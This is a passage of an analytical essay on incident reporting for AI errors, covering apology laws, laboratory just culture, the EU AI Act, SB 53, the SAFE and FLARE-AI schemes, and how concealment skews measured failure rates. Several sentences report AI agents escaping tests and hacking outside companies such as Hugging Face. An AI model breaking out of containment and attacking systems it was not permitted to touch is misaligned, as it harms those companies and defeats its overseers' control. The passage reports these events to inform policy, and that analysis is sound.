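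Researchers have rarely measured whether kinder treatment makes people report more. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021 on how organisations treat staff after an incident. Staff in supportive workplaces were generally less distressed. But none of the studies followed people over time to see whether they reported incidents or near misses, and only one measured behaviour related to disclosure. Most were one-time surveys, so the link between support and lower distress may exist because staff who were coping well viewed their employers more favourably.

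### When an apology gives the patient a case

Most American states have tried protecting doctors with apology laws, which prevent a patient's lawyer from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that doctors would then apologise more and patients would sue less.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested this using an insurer's claims records from 2004 to 2011, which covered about 90% of American doctors in one specialty. The laws made little difference to doctors who regularly performed surgery. Doctors who did not perform surgery became more likely to be sued, and the average payment on claims against them rose.

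McMichael and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what patients already know. Surgical patients tend to be aware that something might go wrong, while other patients may not learn of an error until the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient now knows there is something to look for. In the economic model, apologising makes detection certain, while the law leaves most of the penalty in place. This explanation is an inference, because the insurer's data cover claims and not apologies.

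An apology law therefore protects doctors less than the "use immunity" that Reynard considered essential in aviation, because use immunity also covers information derived from a report. A rule for AI modelled on apology laws might bar lawyers from quoting an officer's report of an AI error in court. It would do little to protect the officer who reported the phantom colleague, because the defence could then obtain the video and prove the mistake without the report.

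Other evidence is more favourable to apology laws. Ho and Liu found that malpractice payments were about $32,000, or 13%, lower in states with such laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. Their database contains only cases that ended in a payment, so it cannot show whether more patients sued. But it covers every specialty, whereas McMichael and colleagues studied only one, and the laws may well affect specialties differently.

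The Michigan results don't contradict those of McMichael and colleagues either. A Michigan patient who learned of an error was also offered compensation, whereas an apology law offers the patient nothing. McMichael and colleagues advise doctors to apologise only as part of a formal disclosure programme.

### What laboratory workers keep to themselves

Interviews can reveal whether someone failed to recognise an incident or decided not to report it. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025), Viji Vijayan, a laboratory-safety consultant in Singapore, interviewed 15 people who worked with infectious agents and five from commercial aviation. Twelve of the 15 laboratory workers said their organisation had a reporting system but that people used it only for serious incidents. Two said their managers encouraged reporting, and one had no reporting system.

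The 12 said they weighed up each incident before deciding whether to report it. They mentioned blame, stigma, looking clumsy and losing their jobs, but also complicated paperwork. Some disliked that the safety department responded to incidents by emailing everyone new rules instead of asking why the incident had occurred. AI users could also worry about how their organization will respond. If an officer reports an error in a draft and the department bans the software, colleagues may resent the officer.

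One worker was retrieving HIV samples without safety goggles when the vials burst and some drops got into the worker's eyes. Fearing a scolding, the worker hesitated even to tell a supervisor, and reported the incident only after a colleague argued hard for it. The incident was obvious, and reporting it was in the worker's own interest because it would lead to medical care. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that fear can outweigh a strong reason to report.

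In another case, a needle punctured a worker's glove during an experiment with dengue virus. The worker felt a scratch but found no mark on the skin, and did not report it, although the protocol required a report. The worker seems more likely to have thought that nothing reportable had happened than to have feared blame, and clearer rules might have changed that judgement.

Blaming one person also hid the cause of a centrifuge explosion. Senior staff had taught newcomers to skip weighing the tubes, a step meant to keep the machine balanced. After the explosion, people accused the last person who had used the centrifuge, although nobody had been balancing the tubes. Like the B-17 investigators, they blamed a person instead of correcting the cause.

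Protection can work slowly. One supervisor who encouraged reporting said it took the team two or three years to stop seeing reports as negative. Team members now file reports without being asked, but they still tend to ignore anything short of a serious accident.

All five aviation workers said the law required their industry to have a just culture policy and made it illegal not to report. As in Denmark, the protection came with a duty to report, so the contrast with laboratories does not show what protection achieves on its own. The comparison is also loose because Vijayan recruited people from her own network and asked the two groups different questions. She asked laboratory workers whether they were afraid to report, but asked aviation workers how organisations could address that fear.

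### When AI contributes to the harm

Like the air traffic controllers Franchina described, doctors who use AI can be blamed for following bad advice or for overriding good advice. A saved copy of the recommendation would help a patient's lawyer in either case, so a doctor might avoid the tool or follow its advice against their own judgement.

Hospitals would also have trouble recognising the AI's part. Suppose an AI program drafts a clinical note that leaves out an allergy, and the patient then has a bad reaction to a drug. Staff might take the reaction for a known side effect and report nothing. If they did report it, they might honestly describe it as a prescribing error, because the prescriber may not know that AI wrote the note. The inspector general's newest figures don't measure how often this happens, because they cover patients who left hospital in 2018, before doctors had chatbots.

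Too much trust in a machine can have the same effect as fear of blame. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed or injured several patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators kept discounting the incidents, partly because they trusted the design too much.

Even complete immunity would not lead users to report some failures, because no individual user could notice them. Kroll and colleagues also describe a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the program systematically underestimated their needs. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little reason to doubt it, because the pattern shows up only when somebody compares many patients.

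## What AI incident schemes offer the person who reports

An officer who wants to report the phantom colleague outside the department now has several places to try. But none of the main AI incident schemes promises to protect users from punishment for errors in work they signed. EU and Californian law protect some employees who report their employers, and an industry proposal offers companies confidentiality.

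The table compares two laws (the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53), the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a reporting website called FLARE-AI, and the public databases that editors build from news stories.

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | Protection for the reporter | Near misses | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems must | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Whistleblower protection for workers who report breaches of the Act | No | No duty to share lessons across the industry |
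| SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models must, and the public may | State emergency services office | Protection from retaliation for some of the developers' employees | Mostly no | Anonymised yearly summary |
| SAFE (draft) | Member organisations would have to | The exchange | Confidentiality, but no legal protection | Some | Preliminary reports where appropriate, and safety advice |
| FLARE-AI (demo) | Anyone may | Recipients the reporter chooses | No immunity, and anonymity may depend on the recipient | Yes | Depends on the recipient |
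| News-based databases | Anyone may submit a news story | The database's editors | None | If journalists cover them | Every entry |

### Laws that make developers report

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to a national authority, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The deadlines start once the provider knows of the incident and finds that its system caused it or probably did, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents they identify. A police officer would therefore normally tell their department, which would pass the report on and could still discipline the officer.

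The duty will have little effect for some time. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 73 itself, but providers seem to have no high-risk systems to report on until those dates.

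Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a police force buys a drafting tool today, the rules might not cover the tool until 2030, and then only if it counts as high-risk. A chatbot that a lawyer uses to write a brief probably doesn't count as high-risk.

The amendment also requires some companies to report to the AI Office, the EU's own AI regulator, instead of a national authority. They are mainly companies whose high-risk systems run on general-purpose models they built themselves. The AI Office can fine them for breaking the Act and for giving misleading answers to its questions, so they would be reporting to the body that can punish them, as American pilots did before NASA took over collecting the reports.

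EU whistleblower law protects workers from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act. That would help an employee whose company hid a serious incident. It would offer much less protection to an officer who reported a false statement in their own work, because the statement may not breach the Act, and discipline for signing it may not count as retaliation.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, protects an even narrower group. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who handle the most serious risks and warn about catastrophic danger. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but the law doesn't shield them from penalties for their own part in an incident.

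The threshold for a compulsory report is also high. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said this did not meet the threshold. A court case invented by an AI would fall far below it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, and that by November the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

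### An aviation scheme for companies

SAFE resembles aviation reporting more closely. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange for AI security incidents and near misses, with analysis "focused on learning rather than blame". Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and other companies wrote the draft. Nvidia's Justin Boitano said they modelled it on NASA's system, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). He compared the software that runs an AI agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

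Members would have to report an AI system that broke into somebody else's computers, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would work to these deadlines, which come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive:

- as soon as possible, tell the affected organisations;
- within 72 hours, tell customers about a credible exposure of their data;
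- within four business days, send SAFE a confidential report;
- within 30 days, publish a preliminary factual report where appropriate;
- within 90 days, give an update on the repairs.

This list does not cover a false sentence in a police report, and SAFE would do little even for users whose errors are on the list. NASA takes reports from individuals, and the FAA then waives their penalties within limits. SAFE would take reports from organisations and would not waive any penalties. Suppose an engineer at a member company gives an agent too much access, as someone apparently did at Amazon, and the agent breaks into a customer's system. The company would have to preserve the prompts, permissions and credentials, which could show who made the mistake. None of SAFE's announced terms would stop the company from disciplining the engineer.

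Companies would not get legal protection either. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams already exchange information about attacks, but admitting that your own agent attacked someone is a different kind of disclosure. When the alliance behind SAFE published the draft, its members did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models had escaped from tests and hacked other companies. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

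### Schemes open to anyone

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw or incident, so the officer could use it without deciding whether the phantom colleague had caused harm. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes its form, which has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The reporter then chooses recipients, such as developers, security agencies and incident databases. Zhu and colleagues estimate that contacting a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

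Saving that time matters most for near misses, where the reporter gains nothing personally. At its launch, though, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Zhu and colleagues also compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that their rules on anonymity and disclosure varied widely, so an officer who sent one report to five recipients might be promised different protections by each.

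Much of this work aims to help independent researchers who test AI systems. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers legal language that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. A developer can promise not to take action against a researcher for testing its product, but it cannot waive the officer's penalties.

Anyone can also submit to the AI Incident Database or to AIAAIC, a similar collection, but both rely on media reports, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). An officer who wanted to enter their own mistake would first need a journalist to report it. Most of the errors in these databases are already public, so the databases can't offer much protection to the people who made them.

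### Lessons from nine industries

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared incident reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They looked at each system's goals, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, how serious they must be, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards.

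The most basic choice in designing an incident scheme is whether to learn from failures or hold someone accountable for them. Few systems do both, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to a body that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each purpose. The officer could explain to a neutral body how the nonexistent colleague got into the report, and the person the officer arrested could complain to an authority that can investigate the department.

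Having a neutral body receive reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will take part. The American railway regulator set up a confidential scheme modelled on the aviation one and had NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect similar trouble with AI developers, who compete fiercely and have almost no unions. In aviation, unions help run another of the voluntary programmes. A scheme for users who sign off on their work might do better, because many police officers and nurses have unions, and lawyers have bar associations. These bodies could negotiate the protections and vouch for them.

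Users may also prefer to report somewhere familiar. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A button inside the drafting tool would probably collect more reports than a government website. But the reports would go to the company that sells the tool, which might prefer to blame the user, so the company would need a duty to pass the reports on.

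Reports of near misses are the easiest to protect. Wei and Heim found general agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt. Near misses are also far more common than incidents that cause major harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A law that covers only serious harm therefore excludes most of what users could report.

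Compulsory reporting works better for serious harm, if the rules leave little room for argument. Some American states exempted stolen data from breach-reporting rules if it was encrypted, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A duty to report "AI errors" would create a similar loophole, because a company could blame the person who signed off the work instead of the AI. It would be safer to require a report whenever AI-drafted work contains a serious falsehood, whoever was at fault. SAFE's draft takes this approach to agents that attack real systems they have mistaken for a test. The mistake "may explain an incident", but members must still report the incident.

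Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), want to combine three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, other people and groups could report voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. All three would collect the same minimum information, and an independent board would investigate the most serious cases. Dixon and Frase argue that each kind leaves gaps on its own. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare, for instance, missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

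The voluntary channel would best suit a user who signs the work. But Dixon and Frase recommend compulsory reporting for "relevant AI actors", and the definition of AI actors they cite includes end users. If lawmakers made individual users report their own errors, the penalty for not reporting could discourage users from rereading old work. Putting the duty on employers and AI companies would avoid this problem.

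### Objections to protecting AI companies

Proposals to protect people who report often extend the protection to developers. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, because developers are reluctant to disclose anything that could be used against them. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who report early and candidly.

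Critics reply that this would excuse the companies best able to prevent harm. In a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the escapes that became public in the summer of 2026. He adds that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report, whereas the public learned about the escapes only because the companies chose to disclose them.

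The second point could also support immunity, since waiving a fine weakens deterrence little when nobody else would discover the failure. But an AI company partly controls the chance of discovery because it decides what records to keep, so immunity for failures that rarely come to light would reward poor record-keeping. A safe harbour should therefore cover only companies that preserve the evidence and report promptly, and it should reduce their fines without cancelling the compensation they owe the people they harmed.

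Confidentiality can also prevent others from learning from an incident. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who wrote the CircleID article, once reported himself to NASA after he misheard an instruction and flew through the edge of controlled airspace. He trusted NASA because it was a public body that could not punish him and had nothing to sell. SAFE has no equivalent public body, since governments could take part only as observers. Accascina worries that companies will treat embarrassment as a security risk, and proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing the lessons. Under his proposal, companies could correct mistakes and point out specific dangers, but could not decide alone what to withhold.

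SAFE's draft would have members publish preliminary reports within 30 days, subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". The effect of this commitment would depend heavily on who applies those constraints. Accascina's rule would work well for users who sign AI-drafted documents. For example, a public notice could say that a named drafting tool had added an absent colleague to a police report, without naming the officer or the case.

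### Lawsuits and victims

A report can also help someone sue the person or company that filed it. According to TinyFish, a company newsletter, SAFE's draft says that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The newsletter warns that lawyers could demand the evidence members preserve. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from such demands. Like Arlen, they warn that companies fearing lawsuits may keep fewer records.

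Lawmakers could protect the report itself but not the underlying records. An injured person could then still obtain the AI's drafts and logs, but could not use the reporter's account as an admission of fault. This would work better for companies than for the officer, whose report could still alert the other side to the mistake, as a doctor's apology can.

Lawmakers shouldn't remove that risk by hiding the error from the defendant. If a false statement in a police report helped to jail someone, that person has a stronger claim to the truth than the officer has to confidentiality. A scheme for users who sign AI-assisted documents could protect only those who correct the record, much as the Environmental Protection Agency reduced fines only for firms that fixed their violations. SAFE's draft includes an early warning to affected organisations, but a scheme for police reports or medical notes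 would also have to warn affected individuals.

### Protecting the user while others pay

Victims can receive compensation even if the user isn't punished, as long as someone else pays. Suppose an AI tool leaves an allergy out of a medical note, a doctor signs the note after an ordinary check, and the patient suffers $50,000 of harm. The doctor reports the mistake within a week. The hospital doesn't discipline the doctor, but it tells the patient about the mistake and pays the $50,000. If the tool was defective, the hospital can recover some of the money from the developer.

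The hospital, however, may now want the doctor to keep quiet. If the patient had only a 20% chance of discovering the mistake without being told, silence would cost the hospital $10,000 on average, compared with $50,000 for honesty. A penalty for concealment would work better here than a self-reporting discount, which would come out of the patient's compensation. If a hospital that hid a known error had to pay another $200,000, silence would also cost it $50,000 on average (a fifth of $250,000). The doctor would still need protection from retaliation and somewhere outside the hospital to report the error.

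The developer should also bear part of the cost, or it will have little reason to fix the tool. But if it paid for everything, hospitals would have less reason to give doctors time to check the tool's drafts. One reasonable split is for the hospital to pay more for errors a doctor should catch in an ordinary reading, and for the developer to pay more for errors a careful reader would miss. To apply this split, a court would need the tool's original draft and an honest account of how the doctor used it. Doctors are more likely to give that account if they don't fear punishment, so protecting users could make it easier to hold developers liable.

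Lawyers who work alone have no employer to pay for them. A court could still waive the fine for a lawyer who reports an invented citation before anyone notices, but make the lawyer pay for the time the other side wasted looking for the case.

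## What concealment does to measured AI failure rates

Suppose a police department wants to know whether officers make more mistakes in reports when they use AI than when they write alone. It has to count the reports and the mistakes in each group. When an officer hides their AI use, the department counts that report, and any mistakes in it, in the wrong group.

### Three ways of hiding AI use

Suppose officers write 10,000 reports in a year, 4,000 of them with AI. Serious mistakes appear in 3% of the reports written with AI (120) and 2% of the other 6,000 (also 120). Assume for now that the department finds every mistake, so it can only be wrong about which reports involved AI.

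| What the department learns | Reports recorded as AI | Apparent error rate with AI | Apparent error rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI use | 4,000 | 3% | 2% |
| Half of AI use, whether or not the report is faulty | 2,000 | 3% | 2.25% |
| Half of the correct AI reports and a fifth of the faulty ones | 1,964 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| A fifth of the correct AI reports and four fifths of the faulty ones | 872 | 11% | 1.6% |

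A penalty for using AI could produce the second row, because officers decide whether to disclose the tool before anybody knows if the report is wrong. The department still measures the AI error rate correctly, since the disclosed reports are a fair sample of all AI-assisted reports. But it attributes 60 of the AI-assisted mistakes to officers working alone, so the gap in error rates between the two groups looks smaller than it is.

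In the third row, officers are more likely to hide their use of AI when something has gone wrong, like the lawyers who called invented cases typing errors. The department sees 1,940 correct AI reports and only 24 faulty ones, and counts the other 96 faulty reports as human work. It concludes that AI cuts the risk of a mistake by more than half, when AI actually raises it by half.

The fourth row resembles what happens in the courts. Few lawyers mention AI in a sound brief, but citing an invented case often leads to an investigation that exposes the use of AI. In this row, the department sees 776 correct AI reports and 96 faulty ones, so AI appears to fail almost four times as often as it actually does.

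When errors are rare, the apparent AI failure rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the ratio of the share of faulty uses that come to light to the share of correct uses that do. In the third row, this ratio is 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4, so a true rate of 3% appears as 1.2%. The apparent rate therefore stays accurate even when users hide much of their AI use, provided they hide faulty and correct uses equally. A harsher penalty for errors could move the ratio either way, because it gives users more reason to hide faulty uses and gives opponents more reason to expose them.

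In all four rows, 240 of the 10,000 reports contain a mistake, so the department can trust its overall error rate of 2.4% even when it can't trust the split. Once officers start hiding the mistakes as well, it can't trust the overall rate either.

### From a mistake to a database entry

Public incident databases lose far more mistakes than this department does. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six stages that an incident must pass before it appears in one. For the phantom colleague, they would be:

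1. **Detection:** somebody notices that the colleague wasn't there.
2. **Attribution:** they realise that the AI added the colleague.
3. **Recording:** somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

Losses compound from stage to stage. The table shows what happens to 10,000 AI mistakes at each stage under a mild penalty and a harsh one. The percentages are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

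| Stage | Pass under mild penalty | Mistakes left | Pass under harsh penalty | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 5,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | 50% | 2,500 | 40% | 2,000 |
| Recording | 80% | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 1,000 | 30% | 360 |
| Capture | 20% | 200 | 20% | 72 |
| Scope | 50% | 100 | 50% | 36 |

Punishment mostly affects attribution, recording and disclosure. Users can blame their own typing, employers can avoid keeping drafts that a lawyer might demand, and either can say nothing. Punishment can also reduce detection if it makes people afraid to reread old work. It has less influence over the last two stages, which depend on journalists and editors, though it can sometimes help incidents get through them. A court order fining a lawyer is a public document, and without such orders Charlotin's list would be very short.

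Each percentage in the harsh column is at most two-fifths lower than its counterpart in the mild column, yet the database ends up with 64% fewer entries. If the harsh penalty also made people more careful and halved the number of mistakes, the database would receive 18 entries instead of 100. The penalty would then seem to have prevented 82% of mistakes, when it had prevented 50%.

A successful blame-free scheme would have the opposite problem, since it could make AI appear twice as dangerous as before. If it raised disclosure from 50% to 100% under the mild penalty, the database would receive 200 entries instead of 100, which would still be only 2% of the mistakes.

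Evidence about the first stage is limited. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems in use and found that no monitoring had raised an alarm in 53% of them. People discovered these failures later, through means such as complaints or manual checks. The sample is small, and because it can't include failures that nobody noticed, silent failures are probably more common than it suggests. Recording can also fail after somebody reports an event, as when the FAA left nearly half of pilots' near misses out of its first count.

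### What the databases can and can't count

Two of the best-known databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, had 1,460 and 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Part of the difference arises because the OECD's software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so a story that runs for months can become several incidents.

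Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm when Americans came to them for support with either. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. They then made their own estimate from OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT and data on how many people use chatbots.

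| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking such support | About 4 million | About 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose while the risk per conversation fell, and a count of incidents could not have shown that fall. The estimates are rough. They assume that other chatbots perform like ChatGPT, and Mengesha and colleagues' uncertainty calculation gives only 59% weight to the conclusion that use rose while the risk per conversation fell. The method did not rely on user reports, but it did require OpenAI to publish unflattering numbers.

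*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of AI agent events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. It focuses on 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action itself. Somebody suffered real harm in 24% of these, but Kumar and colleagues warn that this figure describes their collection, not the risk of using an agent. Security researchers usually publish weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, whereas an agent that malfunctions at work tends to make the news only if it does damage. When Kumar and colleagues excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most, the share with real harm rose to 40%.

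Only 36 of the 487 records concern a person who acted on an AI's output, as a user who signs AI-assisted work does. In 31 of those 36 (86%), somebody suffered real harm. The true share of harmful mistakes among those that reach a user is probably lower, because users catch many mistakes that nobody publishes. Kumar and colleagues also don't know how often people used agents, so they can't calculate a failure rate.

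Companies rarely supply the missing reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that only 33 (1.7%) had been reported there. This doesn't prove that the companies hid the rest, because the filings exist to inform investors, and one bad search result matters little to a company the size of Alphabet. But the incident databases depend on press coverage, so they will miss incidents that neither companies nor journalists report.

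Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether companies had warned investors about each kind of risk. The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but only 2% of those that damaged society more broadly, for instance through disinformation. The researchers suggest that companies disclose a risk when it could cost them money, so fines might lead them to disclose more risks. We would expect a fine to have the opposite effect on an officer. The difference is that a company can be liable for misleading its investors, so it faces penalties for concealment as well as for the harm. The warnings tend to be general, though, and give little detail about particular failures.

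Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, adds that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that attract attention or fit a current debate. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes a similar point about harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. An ordinary mistake in a signed document is unlikely to appear in either collection unless it causes a scandal.

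### Falling incident rates

Comparing two periods can avoid some of these problems. If a database always captures 1% of mistakes, its count will double when mistakes double. Mengesha and colleagues rely on a constant share like this to study trends. The method works worst for judging the effect of a change in punishment, because a new penalty may change the share of mistakes that people report. If mistakes rise from 1,000 to 1,200 while reporting falls from 10% to 5%, the count drops from 100 to 60.

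The insurance report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a measured failure rate can depend on the reporting rate. It combines four measures of AI incidents, including lawsuits and entries in the AI Incident Database, into one measure, and several measures of AI use into another. From 2023 to 2025, the incident measure grew almost fourfold and the usage measure about nineteenfold, so measured incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80%.

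If the incident measure had captured 10% of failures in 2023 and 2% in 2025, the true failure rate would hardly have changed. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing because journalists lose interest as AI becomes routine. Still, a fivefold fall in the share of failures captured in two years would be surprising, especially as some measures, such as the accounts Anthropic banned, don't depend on journalists. AI probably became safer per use. But banned accounts and lawsuits are weak evidence about mistakes in signed work, and Trout and colleagues accept that the true failure rate inside companies is unknown, because companies keep quiet to protect their reputations.

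### Bounds on the true rate

Researchers who don't know how much is missing can still work out which failure rates fit the data. The department in the third row of the first table found 24 mistakes in the 1,964 reports that officers said involved AI, and 216 in the other 8,036. If the software company tells the department that officers used AI for 4,000 reports, without saying which ones, the second group must contain 2,036 hidden AI reports.

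If none of the 216 mistakes was in a hidden AI report, officers made 24 mistakes in 4,000 AI reports, a rate of 0.6%. If all of them were, officers made 240, a rate of 6%. The true rate of 3% is within this range, but so are rates that would make AI much safer than an officer working alone. The department can't tell which is better just by knowing the total amount of AI use.

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds like these for incomplete data, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends applying his methods to incident databases. The range is usually wider for these databases because the number of mistakes is uncertain too. Suppose users report 20 mistakes, and researchers believe this is between 10% and 50% of the total. The true number is then between 40 and 200. If employers have recorded 10,000 uses of AI but up to 10,000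 more may be hidden, the failure rate could be anything from 0.2% (40 in 20,000) to 2% (200 in 10,000).

Additional assumptions narrow the range, but they must be justified. A researcher might argue that users report at least a quarter of mistakes because most are easy for others to discover. That would reduce the upper limit from 2% to 0.8%, but the argument might no longer hold if punishment became harsher. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

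Published ranges often cover only some of the uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues calculate that 27% to 42% of the events in which an agent acted involved real harm, depending on how they classify cases where it's debatable whether the agent or a person acted. That range doesn't include the uncertainty from events missing from the registry.

### Measuring failures without confessions

The department could estimate the error rate more precisely, without any officer having to admit using AI, by checking the software logs for some of the 216 mistakes in the "no AI" group. If it checked 50 and found AI use behind 22, it could estimate that about 95 of the 216 involved AI. Adding the 24 it already knew about gives an error rate of about 3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate would probably be between 2.3% and 3.6%, instead of between 0.6% and 6%.

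#### Usage logs

Logs can reveal AI use that people don't mention in surveys. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues directly asked 504 people who do paid research tasks on the website Prolific whether they had used AI to help with a task, and 11.3% said they had. They also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with 712,930 completed tasks. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one task.

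The groups aren't the same, since about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. But if 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a task, they alone would make up 43% of all the workers surveyed, almost four times the share who admitted it. Some may have been hiding it, and others may have forgotten or not thought that one quick question counted.

Yet AI had helped with only 1% of the tasks, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of uses, so a survey that asks whether people have *ever* used AI is nearly useless for this purpose. Assuming that 68% of people meant 68% of tasks would overstate AI use by a factor of almost 70.

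The logs were also incomplete. More than three-quarters of the people who shared their histories also used another AI service more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues didn't have those records. They also couldn't see how much of ChatGPT's answer ended up in the finished work. Because a log doesn't show whether an answer was right, it can be used to count uses but not failures.

Logs help explain a failure once somebody has found it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the organisations using their agents keep records of what each agent did and which tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. Public databases rarely contain these records because they may be sensitive and reporting is voluntary.

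#### Random audits

An auditor who checks a random sample of signed work can estimate the error rate without relying on what users report. It helps if the auditor doesn't know which documents involved AI, because an auditor who distrusts AI may look harder for its mistakes.

Random audits must cover many reports to measure rare errors precisely. If an auditor found 12 mistakes in 400 AI reports, the estimated error rate would be 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 5.2%. To distinguish reliably between error rates of 3% and 2% in two kinds of report, the department would need to check about 3,800 of each. It could reduce the work by checking more of the reports where mistakes are likely, then adjusting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

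Auditors also miss mistakes that look plausible. If a police report wrongly places an officer's colleague at the scene, a reader can't tell without watching the video, which may not show everyone there. Edmondson's hospital investigators visited each unit every day and still couldn't determine how many errors it had actually made. An audit can't separate AI errors from human ones if nobody knows which documents involved AI, so it works best with logs of AI use.

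#### Automatic citation checks

Software can check citations on a scale that no auditor could match, without relying on authors to admit their errors. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. They found nearly 300 papers that cited work that does not exist, half of them from the most recent conference.

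A much larger study of biomedical papers, which *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises, found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. That is a tenfold increase per paper, but it doesn't measure the change per use of AI. If ten times as many authors were using AI to find references by 2026, the tools could have been failing at the same rate as before.

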